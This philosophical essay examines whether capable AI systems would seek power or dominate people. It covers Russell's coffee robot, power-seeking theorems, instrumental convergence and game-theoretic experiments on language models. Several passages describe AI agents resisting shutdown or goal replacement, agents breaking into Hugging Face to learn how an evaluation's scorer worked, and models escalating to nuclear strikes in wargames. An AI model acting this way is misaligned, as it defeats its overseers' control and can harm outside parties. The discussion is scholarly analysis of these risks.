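Anna wanted control of the sluice to save her crop, not because she had an urge to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar point about machines when he wrote that "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no drive to survive.

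In a 2019 online exchange with LeCun and Zador, Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from delivering coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, pressing the button raises the chance of delivery from 99 to 100 per cent, so the robot presses it, although it has no survival instinct or liking for power.

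LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would leave out a safeguard. If delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and pressing the button carries a penalty of 0.05, it won't press. This works well for actions the designers have thought of, but to cover the rest, they would need a penalty for anything that takes control away from people, which is much harder to specify.

Pinker argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what we meant. In response to the worry that a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, he said that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting people's intentions are part of intelligence. But this conflicts with his own distinction between thinking and wanting, since a machine may know that the townspeople do not want to drown and still give that no weight. Still, designers can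 try to make a system use its understanding of our intentions when it follows instructions. Tarsney notes that some philosophers think agents built on language models are safer than other kinds for this reason, or at least easier to reliably align with what people want.

The coffee robot illustrates instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. These include staying in operation, getting money and information, and keeping one's goals unchanged, since an agent that makes paperclips would make fewer if it stopped wanting to make them. All of these means increase an agent's power to get what it wants.

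### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of this claim. They represented the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy gets the agent as much reward over time as possible.

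Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork in the road. The left road leads to the mill, where the robot must stay for good. The right road leads to a square, from which it can go to either the bakery or the smithy and stay there. Only its long-run average reward matters, so the journey makes no difference.

We don't know the robot's goal, so let the reward at each building be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If the robot goes left, it gets 1/2 on average. If it goes right, it can choose the better of two buildings, and the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average. The square therefore gives it more power in the sense that Turner and colleagues defined, which is roughly how well an agent in a given state could do, averaged over many possible goals. For a state *s*, their exact definition is

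POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over reward functions *R* of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward that an agent with goal *R* can collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the agent can no longer change it. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each later step counts, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing just because later rewards count more. The result is 1/2 at the mill and 2/3 at the square.

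The theorem is about which choice is optimal. There are six ways to rank the three buildings. The mill comes first in two of them, and the bakery or the smithy in the other four, so going right is optimal for twice as many rankings as going left. The proof depends on symmetry. If a reward function ranks the mill first, swapping the rewards of the mill and the bakery produces one for which going right is optimal. Each reward function that makes left optimal can therefore be paired with one that makes right optimal, while some make right optimal both before and after the swap.

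Turner and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, this holds whenever the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another. They also proved that, for agents that maximize average reward over the long run, optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of possible final states. If the left road leads to a switch that turns the robot off for good, avoiding that road is optimal for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, an agent that runs into a ghost can do nothing more, so avoiding immediate death is optimal for most ways of scoring the game, including many unrelated to the usual score.

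The proof does not require an evolved instinct, so it rebuts Zador and LeCun's argument if they meant that only natural selection could give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

### How far the theorems reach

In these theorems, "most" counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, but designers favor some goals over others. A mill owner who builds a delivery robot will probably give it the goal of going to the mill, and then it does not matter that most other goals would have sent it to the square. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

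According to Tarsney, the philosopher David Thorstad examined several such theorems in 2024 and argued that they do not strongly support fears of an AI catastrophe. J. Dmitri Gallow also found only limited support for instrumental convergence. He asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do, and found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires and choose options that give it more choices later. But he found no general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself. Gallow also warned that the claim that power is useful is trivially true if "power" means being able to get what you want without giving anything up.

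In his own paper, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim. He defines an agent's power by the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can bring about, and assumes that it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. He then considers an agent with random goals, where no outcome is favoured in advance. If one of two options offers everything the other does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

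Most real choices involve giving something up. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can always predict what a random agent is likely to do in such choices. Suppose a machine cares only about which of four candidates becomes manager of Conrad's quarry. It can either veto one candidate and leave the other three to a fair draw, or weight the draw so that one candidate has a 1/2 chance and the others have 1/6 each. The table shows what each right is worth to two possible machines.

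| | Veto one candidate | Favour one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Values three candidates at 1 and one at 0** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Values one candidate at 1 and three at 0** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We cannot say whether a machine would regard the veto or the right to weight the draw as more power unless we know how easy it is to please. It would prefer the veto if it is easy to please, and the right to weight the draw if it is hard to please.

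This uncertainty matters less if a machine can get nearly everything. In Tarsney's framework, absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no agent of the kind he describes would prefer anything else to it. But an attempt to get it might fail. If a machine values complete control at 1, failure at 0 and its present situation at 0.9, it should try to take control only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it values its present situation at only 0.2, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more informative about systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky.

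### Power for oneself and power over others

None of these theorems shows that an agent would try to dominate anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they said they did not yet understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

Tarsney illustrates the difference between absolute power and domination with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, over the toppings. But none of them dominates the others, because the others defer by choice and could stop.

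Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, because one agent can get the outcome it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. Anna's valley had only one spring, so more control for her meant less for her neighbours. The robot at the fork could take the right-hand road without affecting anyone else's options. But if someone wants to switch the robot off and it can stop them, it gains power by taking away theirs.

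A machine can also harm people without wanting either kind of power for its own sake. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

LeCun said that the agents in the incident were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called such incidents totally preventable, and if he is right, better engineering may be enough to stop them. But his explanation implies that the absence of a drive to dominate did not protect Hugging Face. A company has the same reason to keep a system inside a sandbox whether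 the system would break out from ambition or just to complete a task.

### Machines that act on reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, think that we fear autonomous machines because we confuse autonomy with independence. An independent machine acts without human control. An autonomous one acts for reasons, and they argue that such a machine cannot be unethical:

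1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. An autonomous action therefore cannot be unethical.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Hooker and Kim, like Gewirth, hold that if certain reasons justify my action, they justify the same action for everyone to whom they apply. Suppose that I lie whenever it is convenient. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe the lies and lying would no longer serve my purpose, so my reasons are self-defeating. The principle allows some lies. The people who hid Anne Frank's family could lie to the police, because the lie would keep the hiding place secret even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

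Hooker and Kim apply similar reasoning to overriding another agent's plans. If I override someone's plans for certain reasons, they could conceivably have the same reasons to override mine. I would then be endorsing interference with my own plans, which Hooker and Kim regard as deciding not to do what I have decided to do. They think a principle against such interference would stop autonomous machines from taking over or oppressing us.

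But I can accept that someone else would be justified in trying to stop me without letting them. A tennis player can accept that her opponent has just as good a reason to win, and still try to beat him. Suppose a machine seizes Conrad's quarry and forces people to cut stone, because it needs stone and nobody can resist it. It can consistently accept that anyone with the same need and strength would be justified in doing this to it, and protect itself by making sure that nobody else is that strong.

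Hooker and Kim could insist that the machine's reasons are incoherent, so its behaviour is not really action. But the people in the quarry would be prisoners either way. Enoch's shmagent, the being that lacks some feature of true agency and does not care, raises the same problem. Hooker and Kim partly accept this, since they say that a merely independent machine could ignore any ethical code its designers gave it. They recommend building machines that are autonomous as well as independent, but they do not predict that machines will become autonomous as they become more capable.

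Hooker and Kim also admit that building such a machine would be extremely hard and might be possible only in limited areas such as driving or household chores. One difficulty is finding out what its reasons are. In their example, an ambulance uses its siren to get patients to routine appointments faster. If all ambulances did this, other drivers would ignore sirens. But a programmer could write a separate rule for each route and hour, and every rule would pass the test because it would apply too rarely to change how anyone drives. They answer that the test must apply to the real, general reason behind the rules. That reason may be hard to identify in a large neural network, whose workings are difficult to interpret.

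### Whether intelligence includes reflection on goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with much of what Hooker and Kim believe. He allowed that there might be moral facts that any fully rational agent would recognise and be motivated by. But an agent could be excellent at planning while lacking whatever else full rationality requires, and such an agent might be dangerous.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that arguments for AI catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass us at everything relies on general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reconsider goals. The claim that such a machine might still make paperclips relies on a narrower skill at finding means. They ask why a machine with general intelligence wouldn't realize that making paperclips isn't worthwhile.

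A machine might well question its goal and still keep it. It has to judge any new goal by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, almost every alternative will look worse. Hume would have expected this, because he thought that reasoning needs an existing desire to work with. Müller and Cannon would need to show that general intelligence comes with a standard of its own, as Kant believed.

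Their claim is easier to defend if they mean only that we cannot predict an AI system's goals from the orthogonality thesis. Under that thesis, a brilliant paperclip maker and a brilliant shmoo are both possible. A real system's goals will depend on how people train it. Tarsney therefore treats the difficulty of giving machines the right goals as a separate premise, and he is undecided about how difficult it will be.

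### Whether rational machines would agree on one ethic

Even a machine that satisfied Hooker and Kim's principles might dominate people. Hooker and Kim hold that coercion does not compromise anyone's autonomy if it prevents only unethical behaviour, because unethical behaviour is not an exercise of agency. On their view, a robot is allowed to grab your arm to stop you from stealing a phone, but not to lock you in a closet to stop you from cheating on your taxes, because that would also prevent you from doing many ethical things.

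Suppose the robot considers Joel's protest at the dam unethical. It carries him off the machinery, lets him go, and denies that it has interfered with anything he did as an agent. This denial is very close to what Berlin called a "monstrous impersonation". It would be reasonable only if the robot were sure to be right about the dam and Joel would agree with it once he reasoned well enough.

In a 2025 paper on AI and moral diversity, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors compared social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt. They used the name "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the assumption that, under ideal conditions, rational agents who kept talking would eventually agree on a single ethic. They consider this assumption doubtful and unnecessary, and want designers to treat lasting disagreement as normal. Under their approach, AI systems would follow the norms of the setting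 they work in, communities could adapt those norms, and many overlapping authorities would share control.

Existing moral disagreement does not refute the axiom, since nobody has ever argued under ideal conditions. But a designer has to decide what a machine should do before anyone knows whether the axiom is true. If the machine is designed to assume convergence and the axiom is false, it will treat Joel's reasonable objection as an error to correct. A machine designed to expect disagreement and follow local norms might wrongly help to guard the quarry if everyone with influence in Conrad's district accepts forced labour. Overlapping authorities would prevent this only if at least one of them objected and had enough power to act.

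### Whether AI systems would bargain instead of fighting

AI systems might keep the peace just because fighting is wasteful, even if they share no ethic. As Fearon argued about states, both sides would usually prefer some division of what they are disputing to a war, and better reasoners might be better at finding one.

In *When Would AGIs Engage in Conflict?* (2022), Jesse Clifton and two co-authors discussed artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do most things people can. They argued that capable agents might fight even when all of them would rather not, because they cannot credibly reveal private information or commit to a bargain. They also argued that a conflict that is terrible for us might not be bad by the agents' own standards.

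Spite is one way this could happen. Suppose that the two sides dividing $100 in Fearon's example are AI systems, and that each cares more about depriving the other of a dollar than about gaining one. No split will then satisfy both, and they will fight even if neither has reasoned badly. AI systems might acquire such preferences without evolution, through training in contests where only relative scores count.

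Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. He thinks private information would be a particularly serious problem, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. Bargains would be hard to keep, since a sudden improvement in an AI system could change the balance of power. People and AI systems may also lack the shared conventions that help human enemies limit their wars.

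Either people or AI systems might expect to grow weaker. People might want to shut down a rapidly improving system while they still can. A system whose owners plan to replace its goals next month might have its best chance to resist now. In both cases a promise of good treatment later may not be enough, because the stronger side could break it. Goldstein suggests better ways of measuring AI capabilities, limits on how much they improve, AI systems that resemble people more closely and, more controversially, letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. These measures would make bargaining easier, but only while each side can still harm the other, and a machine as strong as the gentle giant would not need to bargain.

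### Agents that can read each other's programs

AI systems may be better able than people to keep bargains, because a program can sometimes inspect another program before dealing with it. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this possibility in 2004. In Schaefer and Sohn's game, mutual cooperation pays each player $2, mutual defection pays each $1, and defecting alone pays $3. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's text, and both submit "Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise defect." Both cooperate and get $2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and he gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to change. This would also satisfy Hobbes's Foole, because once he has submitted the program, he has no later chance to break his word.

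Requiring identical text is fragile because an extra space would break the agreement. Later researchers designed programs that look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, so differently written programs can cooperate.

Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the idea to private information. In the earlier example, North refused to let inspectors see its army because South might use what it learned to attack. If both sides act through programs, North can verify that South's program will use the information only to set a fair offer, and then reveal its strength. Once South knows how strong North is, it can always offer just enough. South then keeps $40 a quarter of the time and $70 the rest of the time, an average of $62.50, compared with $52.50 when it had to gamble on a low offer. There is no war, and North does no worse than before.

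This is the most promising reason to think that rational machines could escape the problems Hobbes and Fearon described. But it depends on transparency as well as rationality, and the proofs are about short programs with a clear meaning. People cannot predict what a large neural network will do in an unfamiliar situation just by reading all the numbers inside it. Each side must also be sure that the program it has read is the one running, and that no second system is set to act once the agreement is in place.

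Verified commitments can also make threats more effective. When Conrad threatened to burn Tom's hut if their talks failed, Tom had some reason to doubt him, because carrying out the threat would have left Conrad with 50 instead of 60. If Conrad gives the decision to a program that Tom can read, Tom no longer has that doubt. He accepts 10 instead of the 20 he would have got without the threat, and Conrad gets 90. They avoid a fight, but Conrad has more control over Tom than before.

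Tom could try to commit first to a program that rejects any offer below 30. If Conrad reads it before making his own commitment, he does better to offer 30, because he keeps 70 instead of the 60 he would have without a deal. Each man therefore has a reason to commit before the other does. If both commit at the same moment, neither can back down, and the hut burns.

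## Experiments on whether reasoning makes agents more cooperative

Researchers can't test perfectly rational agents, but they can compare agents who reason more with agents who reason less. If conflict comes from a failure of reason, as Berlin's rationalists believed, then people who think longer or more clearly should exploit one another less, and so should language models that work through a problem before answering it.

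These comparisons test the no-domination assumption only indirectly. Every participant reasons imperfectly, and a little more reasoning could make people more selfish even if perfect reasoning would make them just. Most of the experiments also measure cooperation rather than domination. Someone who keeps her money while others pay into a common fund takes advantage of them, but she gains no lasting power over them, and everyone can leave afterwards. The results are more relevant to distrust and broken agreements, which gave even peaceful people in Anna's valley a reason to attack.

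### Quick and slow decisions

In a public goods game, four strangers each receive some money and choose how much of it to pay into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among them. If they all contribute everything, everyone's money doubles. But each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who paid it, so anyone who cares only about her own earnings should keep all of her money.

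In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people contributed more in a public goods game when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. They suggested that people cooperate from habit, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and become more selfish once they have time to notice that it does not benefit them in the game.

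*Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 replications of one of the original experiments, all with plans fixed in advance. Among participants who obeyed the time limits, those under pressure contributed 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 points in the original study. When the researchers included participants who did not obey the limits, time pressure had little or no effect, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

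Excluding participants who miss the deadline can make time pressure appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose that half the participants decide quickly and contribute 70 per cent of their money, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 50 per cent, whatever the time limit. Under time pressure, the slow deciders miss the deadline, so an analysis that excludes them finds an average contribution of 70 per cent. In the other condition everybody waits as required, and the average is 60 per cent. The replicators judged their results consistent with this kind of selection and no causal effect of time pressure. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that reflection makes people either greedy or generous, and ten seconds is not much time to reflect anyway.

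### Groups sorted by intelligence

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) compared people's reasoning ability instead of their thinking time. Students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play games for money. The researchers put those with higher and lower scores into separate sessions without telling them why. The 792 participants included some who played other games or joined groups sorted by personality.

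The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 | 12 |
| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for the rest of the match. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192 points, while defecting from the start earns an average of 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. The defector earns 2 points more than a cooperator would in the first round, but 23 fewer in every later round.

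At first both kinds of group cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but remained at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues traced much of the difference to how people acted after both partners had cooperated in a round. People with lower scores were more likely to defect next, which gained them 2 extra points but ruined a profitable relationship. Each such defection made later partners more wary, so small differences between the groups grew.

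Niceness alone does not explain why the more intelligent players cooperated more. The gap between the groups largely disappeared when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, apart from one high-scoring session in which cooperation rose. The payoffs help to explain this. If every partner either reciprocates or always defects, it pays to start by cooperating in the longer matches when more than about 16 per cent of partners reciprocate. In the shorter matches, the threshold is 38 per cent. By contrast, groups high in agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of their advantage faded with experience.

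Better reasoning can therefore make the same self-interested person less cooperative in one setting and more cooperative in another. She can work out that she gains most by keeping her money in a single public goods game with strangers, but that taking a small profit now from a partner she will meet many times would lose her future gains.

Proto and colleagues also ran a game in which, as in Anna and Ruth's, each player did best to cooperate if her partner cooperated. Both kinds of group soon learned to do so. But in a single round of this game, cooperating was worth the risk once a player was a little over 50 per cent sure of her partner, and she lost some points if she was wrong. Anna had to be almost certain, because a mistake could kill her.

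In other sessions, people with high and low scores played together. Both groups grew more cooperative, and their earnings converged by the end, so the more intelligent players did not go on exploiting the others. Players in mixed sessions earned about 3 points a round more than players with the same score in low-scoring sessions.

However, players in the mixed sessions did not know each other's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players did not trust less able partners as much. They also used a game in which both players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different outcome. When the difference in payoffs was small, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. This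 falls far short of domination, but it suggests that people who know they reason better may use their advantage to get their own way.

An experiment by Burks and colleagues, which Proto and colleagues describe, gives the rationalists some support. One person could send money to another, who then decided how much to send back, and the two did not play again. The second person was in the position of Hume's farmer Alan once Fiona has helped him. People with higher intelligence scores nevertheless returned more when the first person had been generous, and less when the first person had not. They did not behave like the Foole, but the experiment does not show that their intelligence was the reason. They may have cared more about fairness.

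### Language models with and without reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some companies offer similar models with and without this feature, so researchers can vary the amount of reasoning more directly than they can in people.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning. It contributed in 96 per cent of 100 trials of a single public goods game. When they made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed 33 per cent of the time. They then compared models from four companies. The table shows how many times out of 100 each cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it.

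| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version** | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking** | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

The OpenAI and Gemini results are striking, but the other two pairs show that reasoning was not the only influence on cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 usually defected even without extended reasoning, and Claude kept cooperating when it used extended reasoning.

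Reasoning also reduced giving in the dictator game, in which a model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none and cannot respond. The average gift fell in all four model families, for example from 47 points to 30 for Gemini and from 41 to 32 for Claude. This game requires almost no calculation, so being better at working out which choice earns the most points cannot fully explain why reasoning models defect. Reasoning seems to have also changed how much weight the models gave to the partner's points.

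Li and Shirado also gave models a chance to give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had robbed a third party. GPT-4o did this in 98 of 100 trials and o1, a reasoning model, in only 59, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did it slightly more often than its non-reasoning counterpart. Where reasoning makes agents less willing to punish, as it did with o1, it could weaken the informal enforcement that a society without police would need.

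Models then played ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. All-o1 groups cooperated only about 20 per cent of the time and finished with an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, but GPT-4o then started cooperating less. Kavka's uncompromising angels likewise did well only while they were few.

These groups met repeatedly, so the result seems to conflict with what Proto and colleagues found in people. But the students in that study knew that each round had a 75 per cent chance of leading to another. Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would continue, only that future interaction was uncertain. A model that treated every round as the last would have had no selfish reason to cooperate.

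### Models that can reward and punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own common fund. In one group, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and a punishment that cost 1 token took 3 from its target. Each copy would earn 52 tokens a round if they all contributed fully, and 40 if nobody contributed.

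Llama-3.3-70B, a model without built-in reasoning, contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people had in a similar experiment. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed around 14 or 15. None of these four models ever free rode, defined as giving 5 tokens or fewer. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini gave 5.4 tokens on average and free rode 69 per cent of the time, and o1-preview gave 9.2 and free rode 51 per cent of the time.

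Kant's devils would have chosen enforcement, but o1-mini joined the group with punishments only 28 per cent of the time and earned about 40 tokens a round, no more than if nobody had contributed. A selfish player who reasoned well would have looked for a way to earn 52 tokens. o1-mini's failure may have come from too little foresight as well as selfishness.

The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* also fits some of the results badly. OpenAI's o3-mini lets users set its reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the high setting had only one run, in which some copies gave a lot and others almost nothing. But comparing o3-mini's settings isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing Llama with o1-mini, which come from different companies and differ in much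 besides reasoning.

DeepSeek-V3's results are another reason for caution, because they show that the same model can look cooperative or selfish depending on the rules and how the prompt describes them. It never free rode in this experiment, but it contributed in only 23 of Li and Shirado's 100 public goods games.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Wargames come closer to a struggle for domination. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intended action and privately chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement.

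At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to represent accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

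Payne did not compare these models with versions that reasoned less, so his games cannot show that reasoning caused the escalation. But a model could describe the danger well and still make it worse. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides were in a dangerous spiral, then launched a large nuclear attack, arguing that backing down would encourage every other rival. Hobbes gave the same reason for avenging an insult. In another game, Claude recognised a similar spiral and chose to de-escalate.

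Behaviour also depended heavily on whether there was a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost every game without one and rarely used nuclear weapons in those games. In games with a deadline, it always used nuclear weapons and won three-quarters of the time. A player who knows which turn is the last has less to lose by ruining the relationship. However, only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

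The outcome also depended on which models were playing. In the same alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without using nuclear weapons, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less escalation in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, to recommend an action for a real country from a fixed list. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

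Part of the difference may come from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 decisions between them. If each decision independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one, which is still far below 95 per cent. Payne's models were also playing to win. He assigned them leaders with particular temperaments and told some of them that their opportunity might not come again.

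Jensen and colleagues also tested how stable the answers were. When they asked each question about escalation five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A country's situation can justify different advice, but giving different answers to the same question is not a sign of a settled disposition towards war or peace.

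### Whether reasoning or training explains the results

The simplest explanation is that reasoning helps agents get what they already want. This fits the students in the repeated prisoner's dilemma very well, but the language models less well, because it leaves open what the models want.

Students who play these games for money can spend what they win, but the models received points without being told what the points were for or whose points mattered. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing allowed it to "maximize my own payoff", although its instructions did not set that goal. It may have treated the game as a textbook exercise, in which the correct answer is usually the one that earns a player the most. But the exact wording cannot explain everything, because when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and presented the game as a story, o1-mini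 still mostly defected and Llama still cooperated.

Training probably explains much of the rest. Li and Shirado suggest that models became generous because companies trained them to give answers people like. They trace reasoning techniques partly to programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but they admit this is speculative. Payne similarly suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 cautious, and points out that nobody outside OpenAI can check. Companies have changed their training methods since 2025, so the results for o1 and its contemporaries may not hold for later models.

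A better experiment would test one model with reasoning switched on and off, and tell it both its goal and the chance of another round. If reasoning only helps a model pursue the goal it is given, a model told to earn as many points as possible for itself should, with reasoning on, defect more in a single game and cooperate more when another round is likely. A model told to maximise the group's total should cooperate more in both cases. If reasoning made that model cooperate less, the cause would be how companies train models to reason. The rationalists would need a more surprising result, in which a model told to pursue only its own points reasons its way to rejecting that goal and cooperates with a stranger in a single game.
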